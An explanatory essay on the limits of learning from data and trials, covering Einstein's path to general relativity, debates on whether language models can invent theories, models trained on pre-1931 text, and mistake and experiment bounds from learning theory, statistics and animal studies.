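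Other commenters replied that apples are themselves evidence. Matter that obeyed only Newton's mechanics would not form fruit, so a reasoner could ask which simple laws allow apples, cameras and people who point cameras at apples. Even a fake apple would be evidence, because it must have had a maker. This could work for an ideal reasoner that can compute the consequences of whole universes, but it is hard to say how much of it a physically possible machine could do.

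The commenters also disagreed about how long a description of the observer's situation would need to be. A program that reproduces the video must specify the laws of nature, a planet, a camera at some place on it and the apple in front of the lens. One commenter guessed that the laws would take less than a kilobyte, while another thought that the rest would take far more. Since the method penalises total length, it might even select strange laws that allow a shorter description of the camera and the apple.

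If everything takes a megabyte, then K is 8 million bits and the bound rises to about 2.8 million. Three small webcam frames contain 22 million bits in total, and far fewer after compression, so the method could still be making many mistakes when the third frame ends. A gigabyte of video, which one commenter thought might be enough, is much more promising, provided that it shows something on which the theories differ.

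### What Einstein had to go on

Einstein is the usual example of a person who inferred a great deal from very little data. In 1907 he had the equations of electromagnetism and special relativity. He also knew from very exact measurements that the mass that makes a body hard to accelerate equals the mass that gravity pulls on, so everything falls at the same rate. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, notes that Newton had confirmed this equality to one part in a thousand with pendulums and that Loránd Eötvös had later reached one part in a billion. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, introducing his interview with the physicist Adam Brown, says the equality is at the core of general relativity.

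A video of two unequal apples falling side by side shows the same coincidence, to within a per cent or so. titotal argues that the apples count against Newton's attraction because they don't draw together as they fall. But Einstein thought the fact that unlike bodies fall side by side was the best clue available about gravity. He realised that someone falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and that a physicist in an accelerating box in deep space would see dropped objects fall just as they do on Earth. titotal's accelerating spaceship is nearly the same thought experiment as Einstein's box. Yudkowsky is right that the clue is in plain view, but Einstein also had special relativity to combine it with.

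Even so, he needed eight more years and made large mistakes. In 1911 he used the box argument to predict that starlight passing the edge of the Sun would bend by about 0.87 arcseconds (he printed 0.83; an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). That was half the correct value of 1.75. He had allowed for the slowing of time near the Sun but still treated space as flat, and the curvature of space doubles the bending. An accurate measurement would have contradicted his prediction. Astronomers went to the Crimea to make one during an eclipse in 1914, but the First World War broke out and they got no data.

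According to Zahavy, Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations in 1913. The two men dropped them because they wrongly concluded that the equations would not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak and unchanging. Einstein returned to the idea only in 1915, and that November he published the final equations and the value of 1.75. He found the missing factor of two by working out the theory, without any new measurement of starlight, which supports Yudkowsky's view that thought can do more with old data than people expect.

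The old data included the orbit of Mercury. The planet's closest point to the Sun shifts each century by about 43 arcseconds more than Newton's theory accounts for. Einstein's equations of 1913 gave only 18 of these, which was one reason he abandoned them, while his equations of 1915 gave the full amount. He had already written in a 1907 letter that he hoped to explain the anomaly.

Other astronomers had tried to explain the irregularity in Mercury's orbit with an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. The idea was sensible, because in 1846 Urbain Le Verrier had used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to calculate the position of an unknown planet, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of it. Le Verrier later applied the same kind of reasoning to Mercury. This inference was about as good as the first, but astronomers searched for Vulcan and learned that it did not exist.

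Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) calls the Mercury result a postdiction, because astronomers already knew the answer, and gives more weight to predictions such as the bending of starlight. Expeditions led by Arthur Eddington and Frank Dyson photographed the 1919 eclipse from Brazil and from an island off West Africa. Their main measurements of the bending were 1.98 and 1.61 arcseconds, much closer to the 1.75 predicted by general relativity than to the Newtonian value of 0.87.

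If someone had thought no bending, half bending and full bending of light equally likely, a perfect measurement would have given them only log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. A video of an apple has millions of bits, but none of them help decide among the three. Having general relativity among the hypotheses was still extremely useful, because astronomers could use it to work out where to look for those 1.6 bits.

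### Whether a language model could have made the leap

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses Einstein's case to argue that large language models cannot invent theories of this kind. He borrows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of reasoning. *Deduction* applies a rule to a case, and *induction* infers a rule from many cases and their results. *Abduction* proposes an explanation for something surprising, as when someone sees wet streets and supposes it has rained.

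Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced general relativity, because Newton's theory had almost no errors to learn from. A system trained to reduce its errors would have kept Newton's theory and perhaps added the hypothetical planet Vulcan. Deduction could not have produced general relativity either, because it starts from a theory's basic assumptions and can't supply them. That leaves abduction, which Zahavy thinks Einstein managed by imagining the bodily feeling of falling. Language models have read about falling but never felt it, so in his view they can't do the same. He thinks a current model could plausibly derive the equations if given Einstein's assumptions, and find mistakes such as Grossmann's.

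The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports Zahavy's view that language models can choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing symptoms, but cannot invent one for which no words exist yet. As a remedy, he suggests a *world model*, a simulation that an AI system can act in. The system could, for example, cut the cable of a lift and see what happens.

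Zahavy's account of the evidence seems too bleak to me. Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. These two successful theories plainly contradict each other, and anyone who has read about both can find the contradiction. Zahavy compares this kind of conflict to a bug in a program and thinks an AI system might spot it. The hypothetical planet Vulcan is also a less compact explanation than he suggests. Specifying a planet's mass and orbit takes about seven numbers. At 15 bits each, they take 105 bits and explain only Mercury. General relativity has no adjustable number for Mercury. Whether a system that looks for short descriptions would prefer general relativity depends on how many extra bits the curved geometry needs and how much else it explains.

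The inference that Einstein's method was the only possible one is even weaker. Physicists later derived the equations of general relativity quite differently, from assumptions about a particle that would carry the force of gravity. That derivation doesn't require imagining a fall off a roof. But those physicists knew which equations they hoped to reach, so their success doesn't show that anyone would have found that route first.

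*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tries to make the dispute testable by dividing the leap into four steps and testing the first two. Each problem has an obvious default answer that the stated conditions rule out, and only one correct alternative. Several models gave up the default and found the alternative, which counts against the idea that a language model must always produce the most familiar continuation. But the researchers supplied the conditions, whereas Einstein had to work out which conditions a new theory should meet.

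*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) is closer to Zahavy's view. It holds that genuine abduction begins when keeping a theory's existing rules is no longer viable. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) calls his scheme "a starting point, not a foundation", arguing that none of Peirce's three kinds of inference alone explains where new mathematics comes from.

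Some evidence supports a narrower version of Zahavy's worry. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) notes that Kepler could predict where the planets would be decades before Newton found the law that also covers cannonballs and the tides. Keyon Vafa and colleagues, whose work Zahavy cites, trained a model on simulated orbits. It predicted them well, but the force laws implied by its answers were wrong. A model can therefore predict orbits, as Kepler could, without learning Newton's more general law. This result concerns one kind of training, so it doesn't rule out a language model that does better.

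### Models that have read only old text

A more direct test is to train a model only on what people knew before a discovery and see whether it can make the discovery. According to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed doing this for general relativity with a cutoff of 1911. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to forget what came later doesn't work reliably. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead rewrite known discoveries as puzzles without the technical vocabulary, but a model might still recognise the puzzle.

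The choice of year matters because by 1911 Einstein had published both the box argument and his first prediction about starlight. A model that had read everything up to then would already have the idea that Zahavy considers the hard part. Success would be impressive, but the experiment would mostly test the stage that Zahavy already thinks a machine could manage. To test whether a model could come up with the idea itself, the text would have to stop before Einstein's 1907 article.

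Michael Hla has built models with early enough cutoffs. The training data for GPT-1900 ends before the twentieth century, and the data for GPT-1905 ends just before special relativity. He trained GPT-1905 on about 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from digitised English books and newspapers. It has 3.29 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, which makes it small by current standards. According to Hla, its training data includes material on Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, but none on special relativity. Using only English sources is a handicap for this test, since much of the physics Einstein used was in German.

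Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present the larger Talkie in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The test for general relativity won't work on this model, because the theory was already widely available by 1930. The paper instead tests it and related models on writing programs in Python, a language that appeared in 1991. Each model was given a few example programs and 100 attempts at each problem.

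The old-text models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were single simple lines or small changes to an example. In the best case, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this to suggest an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model given 100 attempts could also have found this one-character change by varying the example.

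Poor results from these models would not refute Yudkowsky. Talkie's training text would take a person roughly 4,500 years to read at eight hours a day, so Talkie is very far from his efficient reasoner. Much of that text is also damaged. In controlled tests with the same computing effort, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books made only 30% as much progress as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised that figure to about 70%.

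Good results would be hard to trust, because later knowledge gets into the model. Old books can contain modern introductions and footnotes, and libraries get some dates wrong. An earlier version of Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Its makers also used two current Claude models to train it for conversation, one to grade its answers and one to chat with it, and they accept that this shaped its behaviour.

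One of the two main ways to look for such leaks is to measure how surprising descriptions of events from different years are to a model. For Talkie, the surprise increases after 1930, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840, found that such a rise doesn't identify the cutoff, since it appeared even in a model whose training data included the chronicle used for the test.

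The other way is to ask the model direct questions. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) does so for 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, and counts a correct answer about anything after the cutoff as a leak. This would catch Talkie's knowledge of Roosevelt, but it could easily miss a single footnote about curved space in a reprinted physics book. That footnote would matter more for this experiment than any leaked facts about presidents.

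The people who run the test can leak the answer too. They know what Einstein found, so they know a question about a man in a falling lift is worth asking. If they choose that question from a thousand that a physicist of 1906 might have asked, they give the model about ten bits of help. A fair test would have to let the model choose its own questions, and would have to count its failed theories along with any successful one.

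## How many trials a perfect learner would still need

Solomonoff's bound applies to a learner that predicts data as they arrive. A learner with a goal also has to act, and each act reveals limited information. We can count exactly how many acts a perfect reasoner would need to open a combination lock.

### A lock with 10,000 codes

Suppose a lock has four dials with ten digits each, which makes 10,000 equally likely codes. Each try either opens the lock or leaves it shut. A perfect reasoner can do no better than to try the codes in any order without repeating one, so she needs about 5,000 tries on average and 10,000 at worst. Someone who forgets every try and sets the dials at random needs 10,000 on average. Remembering past tries therefore halves the average number needed, and further intelligence can't reduce it any more.

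If each dial clicks at the right digit, she can solve the dials one at a time, which takes at most 40 settings and 22 on average. If she can also hear which dial clicked, she can turn all four together and finish within ten settings. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, used a larger version, a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Opening it blindly would take fifty billion billion tries on average, but a defect that makes the dials click would cut that to about 500.

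In a third version, a display shows whether the right code is higher or lower than the one she tried. She starts in the middle, and every wrong try removes half of the remaining codes. Thirteen tries are enough for 2¹³ − 1 = 8,191 codes and fourteen for 16,383, so she needs at most 14 tries for 10,000 codes, and 12.4 on average.

How far cleverness can cut the number of trials depends on the feedback that a task gives. The code contains log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, bits of information. A try with the higher-or-lower display supplies close to one bit. The first try on the plain lock supplies only about 0.0015 bits on average, because she was already almost certain that the lock would stay shut. The plain lock takes about 400 times as many tries, even though the number of codes and the reasoner are the same.

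She may still be able to avoid the 5,000 tries. Simon traces the efficiency of human problem solving to two sources, feedback and previous experience. If she knows that the owner used a birthday, written as day and month, only 366 codes remain and she needs about 183 tries. She might also pull on the shackle and feel which dial sticks, which would make the plain lock similar to the clicking one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a strong reasoner to devise quicker tests like this, and they expect most practical problems to allow them. Many do, but whether this lock does depends on how it was made, not on how well she reasons.

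### Feedback on part of an attempt

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) generalize this comparison in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. A learner has to find a hidden sequence of L steps, with S options at each step. For the lock, L = 4 and S = 10. The paper calculates how a measure of difficulty grows under different kinds of feedback.

| What the learner finds out after a wrong attempt | Difficulty grows with | For the lock |
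|---|---|---|
| Only that it failed | Sᴸ | 10,000 |
| Which step was the first wrong one | S × L | 40 |
| The right option for that step | L | 4 |
| The whole right sequence | 1 | 1 |

The last row is for learning from a demonstration. These figures hold only up to constant factors. The measure also isn't a lower limit on trials, since Xu and colleagues describe easy problems for which it is infinite. The learner must also be able to interpret the feedback, and the truth must be among the hypotheses it considers.

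AI companies face the same choice when they train language models by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding success. They can reward only a correct final answer or score each step of the reasoning. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a learner rewarded only for the outcome can need exponentially more experience than one scored at each step, as with the lock. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) finds that learning from outcomes alone need not be much harder when the learner starts with a set of recorded attempts, but the extra difficulty stays small only if those records cover the relevant situations and choices well. For the plain lock, the records would have to include plenty of successful openings, so someone else would already have done the searching.

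Splitting up the feedback doesn't always help. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) finds that pass-or-fail feedback on more, shorter segments greatly speeds up learning, while splitting a total score into more partial scores hardly matters. A total can be enough for the lock because, if a display gives the number of correct digits, the reasoner can change one dial at a time and see whether the number changes. She needs at most 34 tries, so separate clicks wouldn't help her much.

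Detailed feedback can also be wrong. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that the scores for individual steps usually come from another trained model, which may be biased and which the model in training may learn to exploit. A check on the final answer carries less information but is much more reliable. If the reasoner completely trusts a lock that sometimes clicks at the wrong digit, the clicks could add more tries than they save.

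### Counting mistakes

The reasoner at the lock chooses what to try, but a doctor has to treat whichever patients come in. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) analyses a model of learning for situations like the doctor's. In each round, the learner receives a case, predicts yes or no, and finds out whether the prediction was right. The right answers follow one fixed rule from a known list of hypotheses. The learner's score is the number of mistakes it makes with the worst possible rule and order of cases. A limit on that number, like Solomonoff's bound, doesn't show when the mistakes will happen.

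The *halving algorithm* is a simple strategy for this game. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits all the cases so far and predicts whatever the majority of them predict. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses. The true one always survives, so a learner that starts with H hypotheses makes at most log₂ H mistakes, which means at most 19 for a million hypotheses.

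The bound is useful only if the hypotheses are few compared with the cases. The forager from the discussion of Wolpert's theorem had 256 possible rules for eight kinds of berry, and log₂ 256 = 8, so the algorithm may be wrong about every kind.

To find out whether another strategy could guarantee fewer mistakes, one has to look at what an opponent could do. Littlestone's smallest example has five hypotheses and is easy to picture as a lamp with five switches, only one of which works. The lamp is on when that switch is up. In each round somebody sets the switches, and the learner predicts whether the lamp is on. Since log₂ 5 is about 2.3, the halving algorithm makes at most two mistakes. An opponent who picks the settings, and who puts off deciding which switch works, can force two mistakes on any learner:

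1. He puts switches 1 and 2 up and the others down.
2. If the learner predicts "off", he turns the lamp on, which leaves switches 1 and 2 as candidates. He then puts up only switch 1. Both answers are still possible, so he can make the next prediction wrong too.
3. If the learner predicts "on", he leaves the lamp off, which leaves switches 3, 4 and 5. He then puts up only switch 3, and again either answer is possible.

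The opponent's plan is a branching tree of questions in which both answers remain possible at every step. The *Littlestone dimension* is the largest number of steps such a plan can have, which is 2 for the lamp. Littlestone proved that this number is also the smallest limit on mistakes that any learner can guarantee, if the learner doesn't make random choices.

The halving algorithm doesn't always achieve this number. In another of Littlestone's examples, nine hypotheses split five to four on the first case. The five that predict "no" each predict "yes" on just one of five other cases, so a learner left with them needs to make only one more mistake. The four that predict "yes" cover every combination of answers to two further questions, so an opponent can force two more mistakes. The halving algorithm follows the majority and predicts "no", so it can make three mistakes in total. A better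 learner chooses the prediction that would leave it with the easier problem if wrong. Here it predicts "yes" and makes at most two mistakes.

The 10,000-code lock also fits this model if somebody reads out codes and the learner predicts whether each one will open the lock. The log₂ bound allows 13 mistakes, but the halving algorithm makes at most one, because the majority predicts "shut" as long as more than two codes remain. A learner that uses it is right 9,999 times out of 10,000 but doesn't know which code opens the lock until somebody reads it out, so few mistakes in prediction don't imply few trials.

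If the learner must instead say whether the code is above a given number, an opponent can force 13 mistakes by repeatedly asking about the middle of the remaining range. For n possible thresholds, the number is log₂ n, rounded down, an earlier result that Daga and Ramu (2026) restate in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* If the threshold can be any number between zero and one, the opponent never runs out of questions, so there is no limit on the number of mistakes.

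Seeing the questions in advance helps. A list of 1,000 numbers divides the line into 1,001 gaps, and a learner given the whole list can find the gap containing the threshold with at most nine mistakes. However, *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (2023) shows that if the Littlestone dimension is d, seeing the questions in advance never reduces the worst case below roughly log d mistakes. A later result that Daga and Ramu cite raises that lower bound to roughly the square root of d.

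Daga and Ramu worked out the exact dimension for a range with two ends, such as the band of temperatures at which a process works. With 10,000 possible settings there are about 50 million possible bands, so the halving algorithm guarantees at most 25 mistakes, but the best possible guarantee is 24. With at least a handful of settings, doubling their number adds about two mistakes, one for each end of the band. An obvious strategy is to wait for a setting that works and then search for each end by halving, but for about half of the numbers of settings below 100,000, an opponent can force one mistake more than the minimum. When the cases come at random, however, the learner that is optimal in the worst case makes more mistakes on average than the obvious one.

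A learner that can choose the order of the cases needs only two mistakes to find any such band, though this may take 10,000 trials. It starts at the lowest setting and works upward, predicting failure until it is wrong, then success until it is wrong again.

Engineers can face the same trade-off between failures and trials. Suppose a crew wants to know, to the nearest kilogram, how much a type of cable can hold, up to 10,000 kilograms. Assume that a load doesn't weaken a cable unless it breaks it. If the crew halves the range each time, they need 14 tests but may break 14 cables. If they add one kilogram at a time, they break only one cable but may need 10,000 tests. If they can break two cables, 141 tests are enough. They load the first cable with 141 kilograms, then add 140, then 139 and so on until it breaks. They then test the second cable one kilogram at a time, starting just above the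 last load the first one held. The best plan depends on what a cable costs compared with a test, but even a perfect reasoner would have to run more tests to break fewer cables.

The halving algorithm is often impossible to run in practice because the list of hypotheses is too long. If the lamp has 1,000 switches and is on whenever at least one of three particular switches is up, there are about 166 million possible trios. Littlestone's main contribution was an algorithm called Winnow, which keeps just one weight per switch. Every weight starts at 1, and the algorithm predicts "on" when the weights of the switches that are up add to more than 500. If it wrongly predicts "off", it doubles the weights of the switches that are up, and if it wrongly predicts "on", it sets them to zero.

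Winnow, a 1988 algorithm that takes only a few lines of arithmetic, makes at most 61 mistakes on this problem. The halving algorithm would make at most 27, and Littlestone's lower bound shows that no learner can guarantee fewer than 24. Winnow's guarantee is therefore within a factor of three of the best possible, and no system, however intelligent, can improve much on it without better information about the switches.

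### When results vary by chance

All of these learners get answers that are always correct and consistent. But a medical treatment may cure one patient and fail with the next, so one result rules out very little.

Suppose that a new treatment cures either 50% or 60% of patients, and a tester wants at most a 5% risk of error whichever is true. She treats n patients and picks a cutoff between the two rates. In a bell curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, and another 5% lie that far below it. The cutoff must therefore be 1.645 standard deviations above 50% and also 1.645 below 60%. One standard deviation of the share cured is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the true rate, so

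n = (1.645 × (√(0.5 × 0.5) + √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 265

and she decides for 60% if more than about 55% of the patients recover. The number grows with the inverse square of the difference. Telling 50% from 51% with the same risk of error takes about 27,000 trials.

A cleverer tester looks at each result as it comes in and stops when the data favour one rate over the other by 19 to 1. This takes about 130 patients on average, though some runs last much longer. The statistician Abraham Wald devised the method during the Second World War, and he and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer patients on average. A perfect reasoner whose only evidence is which patients recover would therefore still need about 130 patients on average.

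Showing that failures are rare takes even more trials. To show with 95% confidence that a device fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. A device that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 0.999ⁿ chance of n successes in a row, which first drops below 5% at n = 2,995. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 trials. At the same confidence, ten successes in a row rule out only failure rates above 26%. These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble later use, so 3,000 successful engine starts in summer are poor evidence of how reliably the engine will start in winter.

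Knowing the mechanism can sometimes replace these counts. Suppose a type of hook breaks at 10 kilonewtons on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a limiter stops the load at 8. A hook would have to be four standard deviations weaker than average to fail. If breaking strengths follow a bell curve, about one hook in 32,000 is that weak. Engineers could estimate the average and the spread by pulling thirty hooks until they break, but to demonstrate the same failure rate by counting, they would have to test about 95,000 hooks without a failure.

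This calculation is only as accurate as the engineers' understanding of the hook. If the true standard deviation is 0.6, a difference that testing thirty hooks could easily miss, the failure rate is about 1 in 2,300. Thirty hooks also provide very little evidence about whether the bell curve holds four standard deviations from the average. The calculation also leaves out other causes of failure, such as rust and people switching off limiters. The substitution is safe when the engineers know what makes the results vary, can measure it accurately, and have good reason to think that nothing else causes failures at a comparable rate.

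Understanding a mechanism can also help researchers decide what to count. In 2007 the mathematician Persi Diaconis and two colleagues analysed the physics of a tossed coin and predicted that it would land on the side it started from about 51% of the time. Few people would have looked for such a small effect without that prediction. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, then collected 350,757 flips and found a result close to the prediction. Even though they knew which pattern to look for, they needed a huge number of flips to confirm an effect of that size.

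### Watching and intervening

The tester in the medical example decides who gets the new treatment. If she only reads hospital records, 265 patients may not be enough, and even a million may not be. Doctors might give the treatment mostly to healthier patients, who would have recovered more often anyway. More records would then make her estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

An *intervention* is deliberately setting a variable to see what follows, rather than watching it vary. In the 1930s the statistician Ronald Fisher proposed choosing the value at random. If a coin toss decides which patients get a treatment, their health can't influence the choice, so any difference in recovery comes from either the treatment or luck.

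Observation can fail to reveal what causes what, even when every relevant variable is measured. Suppose the speed of a pump and the pressure in a tank rise and fall together, but show no relation among readings taken at the same temperature. The pump may heat the tank, and the heat may raise the pressure. Alternatively, the pressure may affect the temperature, which then affects the pump, or the temperature may drive both. All three accounts predict the same pattern of correlations, so correlations alone cannot distinguish them, however many readings are taken. Other knowledge can help, such as knowing that the pump always speeds up before the temperature rises.

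An observer can identify some causal structures without experimenting. If rain and a sprinkler both wet a lawn and are otherwise unrelated, they are still correlated on the days when the lawn is wet, because if it didn't rain, the sprinkler must have run. This pattern shows that the wet lawn is the effect and that the rain and the sprinkler are causes.

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculated how many experiments it takes to find all the direct causal links among N variables. In each experiment, the experimenter sets some of the variables at random, or none, and observes the rest. Setting a variable lets her see what it influences but cuts off whatever normally influences it. For example, if she sets the temperature and the pressure changes with it, the temperature affects the pressure. If the pressure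 doesn't change, either the pressure affects the temperature or there is no direct link.

Their simplest case has three variables, which allow 25 possible arrangements of causes. Suppose that in the tank, the pump affects both the temperature and the pressure, and the temperature also affects the pressure.

1. The experimenter sets the temperature at random. The pressure follows it, so the temperature affects the pressure. The pump and the temperature are now unrelated, except among readings with the same pressure, so the pump affects the pressure too, as with the rain and the sprinkler. She doesn't yet know whether the pump affects the temperature.
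2. She sets the pump at random, and the temperature follows. That was the last open question. (She could also have settled it just by watching, which would have shown that the pump and the temperature are linked.)

If a perfect learner sets one variable at a time, she can work out how N variables are linked in N − 1 experiments, provided N is more than two. In the worst case she needs all N − 1, even if she chooses each experiment in light of the earlier ones. When every variable is linked to every other and she has never set either of two variables, she may have no way to find the direction of the link between those two. So she has to set at least N − 1 of the variables.

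If she can set many variables at once, she needs only log₂ N experiments, rounded down, plus one. The following plan covers seven variables in three experiments.

| Variable | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | watch | watch | watch |
| B | watch | watch | set |
| C | watch | set | watch |
| D | watch | set | set |
| E | set | watch | watch |
| F | set | watch | set |
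| G | set | set | watch |

Any two rows differ somewhere, so for any two variables there is an experiment in which she sets one and watches the other, which shows whether the first affects the second. For B and D, experiment 2 shows whether D affects B. If it doesn't, either B affects D or they aren't linked, and she can tell which from experiment 1, where she watches both. She never watches D and G together, but she sets G and watches D in experiment 1 and does the reverse in experiment 3, so she tests both directions. The plan works for every pair because no variable is set in all three experiments. An eighth variable would have to be set in all three, so eight variables take a fourth experiment.

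For 1,000 variables, a learner needs 999 experiments if each changes only one variable, but 10 if each can change many at once. As with turning all four dials of the clicking lock together, the reduction comes from the design of the experiments. Better analysis of the single-variable results would not close the gap in the worst case.

Laboratories often can't set hundreds of variables at once. If each experiment can set at most 50 out of 1,000, a formula from Eberhardt and colleagues gives 76 experiments. But 42 are enough, so their claim that 76 are necessary in the worst case seems to be mistaken. The experimenter can leave one variable alone throughout, set 42 variables in a different single experiment each, 861 in a different pair of experiments each, and the remaining 96 in a different trio each. If she spreads the trios evenly, no experiment sets more than 50 variables, and no two variables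 are set in exactly the same experiments.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that no unmeasured variable influences two of the measured ones, that no variable affects itself through a chain of causes, and that the way the experimenter selects her sample doesn't create false correlations. For cases with hidden variables, Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that N experiments always suffice if each manipulates a single variable, or 2 log₂ N if each can manipulate many. For 1,000 variables, the second figure would be about 20 experiments, instead of 10 without hidden variables. Their figures are for the worst case, and an experimenter who already knows some of the causal links may need fewer.

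They also assume that each experiment shows without error which variables are related, as if it had unlimited data. One experiment can therefore involve thousands of trials. A thousand variables form 499,500 pairs, and if none of them were related, a test with a 5% error rate would produce about 25,000 false links. The experimenter needs a much stricter test, which requires many more measurements in each of her ten experiments.

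Eberhardt and colleagues give the example of gene studies, in which researchers can suppress several genes at once, though they note that suppressing a gene isn't the same as setting it at random. Setting about 500 of a cell's genes at random might kill the cell. If it did, the researchers would have to go back to changing a few genes at a time and run many more experiments.

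## How fast people, animals and AI systems learn unfamiliar tasks

Even a perfect reasoner needs some trials in most tasks, and real learners usually need more. But people and animals sometimes solve an unfamiliar problem suddenly, without a series of visible failures first. If they can do this without any relevant experience, trial and error matters less than it seems.

### Apes with sticks

In *The Mentality of Apes* (1917), the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler described chimpanzees on Tenerife solving problems suddenly. In the best-known case, he put a banana outside the bars and gave a male called Sultan two hollow canes, each too short to reach it. Sultan failed for more than an hour. Köhler stuck a finger into the end of one cane as a hint, but it had no effect. Later Sultan was playing with a cane in each hand when the two happened to line up. He pushed the thinner one into the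 thicker one, ran to the bars and pulled in the banana.

Köhler called this *insight*, meaning that the animal grasped how the parts of the situation fitted together. He was arguing against Edward Thorndike, who had timed cats escaping from boxes in the 1890s and concluded that they learned gradually, by trial and error. Sultan's success does look different, but he already knew how to pull in food with a single stick, and the canes lined up by chance. Köhler also couldn't know what his chimpanzees had learned earlier, because they came from the wild.

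For *The Relation of Previous Experience to Insightful Problem-Solving* (1945), Herbert Birch tested six young chimpanzees whose histories he knew well. He put food out of reach beyond the bars, with a hoe placed so that an animal only had to pull the handle to drag the food in. Two got the food within half an hour. Jojo already had a habit of using sticks, and Bard knocked the hoe by accident and saw the food move. Birch then left straight sticks in the chimpanzees' enclosure for three days. Nobody rewarded them for using the sticks, but they came to use them like longer arms, to poke and touch things. When Birch repeated the test, all six got the food within 20 seconds.

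The four that had failed were now at least 90 times faster. All six animals had the sticks before the second test, so there was no comparison group, and the first half-hour with the hoe may have taught them something. But it hadn't helped those four at the time, so the play is the more likely cause. The play involved no hoe and no food to fetch, so it wasn't practice at the task. The chimpanzees needed to know what a stick can do, which they learned in three days of play.

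Robert Epstein and colleagues (1984) controlled their animals' experience more tightly in *"Insight" in the Pigeon*. They trained pigeons to push a box towards a spot on the floor and, separately, to climb onto a box and peck a toy banana. Then they hung the banana out of reach and put the box somewhere else. The birds looked from one to the other for a while, then pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked. Pigeons that had learned to climb and peck, but not to push a box towards a target, didn't solve the problem. Experience explains why some birds succeeded and others failed, but it doesn't explain everything the successful birds did, because nobody had taught them to combine the two skills.

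A learner can also get faster at a whole type of problem. In *The Formation of Learning Sets* (1949), Harry Harlow gave eight rhesus monkeys 344 problems of one kind. Each problem used a new pair of objects, with food always under the same one. Any learner, however intelligent, has to guess on the first trial, but the result shows which object to choose from then on. On the early problems, the monkeys took many trials to settle on the right object. By the end, they chose correctly on the second trial about 97% of the time, almost as well as a perfect reasoner could. Thousands of earlier trials had made this one-trial learning possible, though someone who watched only the last problem would not have seen them.

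### A video game without its familiar cues

Adults often learn a simple video game within a couple of minutes. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much of this speed depends on prior knowledge. They built a small game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids hazards, fetches a key and takes it to a door. Then they made versions that each removed one kind of familiar cue, and gave them to players recruited online.

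| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4 | 11 |
| Misleading pictures, with hazards that look like rewards | 6 | 14 |
| Extra blocks everywhere, hiding which ones are objects | 7.5 | 20 |
| Platforms and ladders that look like the space around them | 5 | 11 |
| Things of the same kind that no longer look alike | 7.5 | 15 |
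| Ladders that need an unusual combination of keys | 5 | 8 |
| All the visual cues removed together | over 20 | about 40 |

All the versions except the one with unusual ladders have the same rules and the same solution. A player who sees the original pictures can guess that spikes hurt and that a key opens a door, and so skips most of the trials needed to learn this. Without the pictures, players had to learn it through attempts in which their character died. They did worse with misleading pictures than with plain blocks, as one would expect when players' prior assumptions don't fit the game.

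The most general knowledge helped players most. Hiding which parts of the screen were objects slowed players more than hiding what the objects were, and so did making similar things look different. Some of the slowdown may have occurred because the displays were confusing to look at, not because they left out information. Dubey and colleagues also tested a learning program that started with no knowledge of games. It needed far more play than people did, but it did about equally well with the original pictures and with a redrawn version that had no recognizable ladders, because it had never known what a ladder was.

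### Games scored by the number of actions

*ARC-AGI-3* deliberately removes many of the same cues. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo key, and can click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* bans letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The games may rely only on very general knowledge that people have from early childhood, for example that objects persist and collide, and that some things pursue goals.

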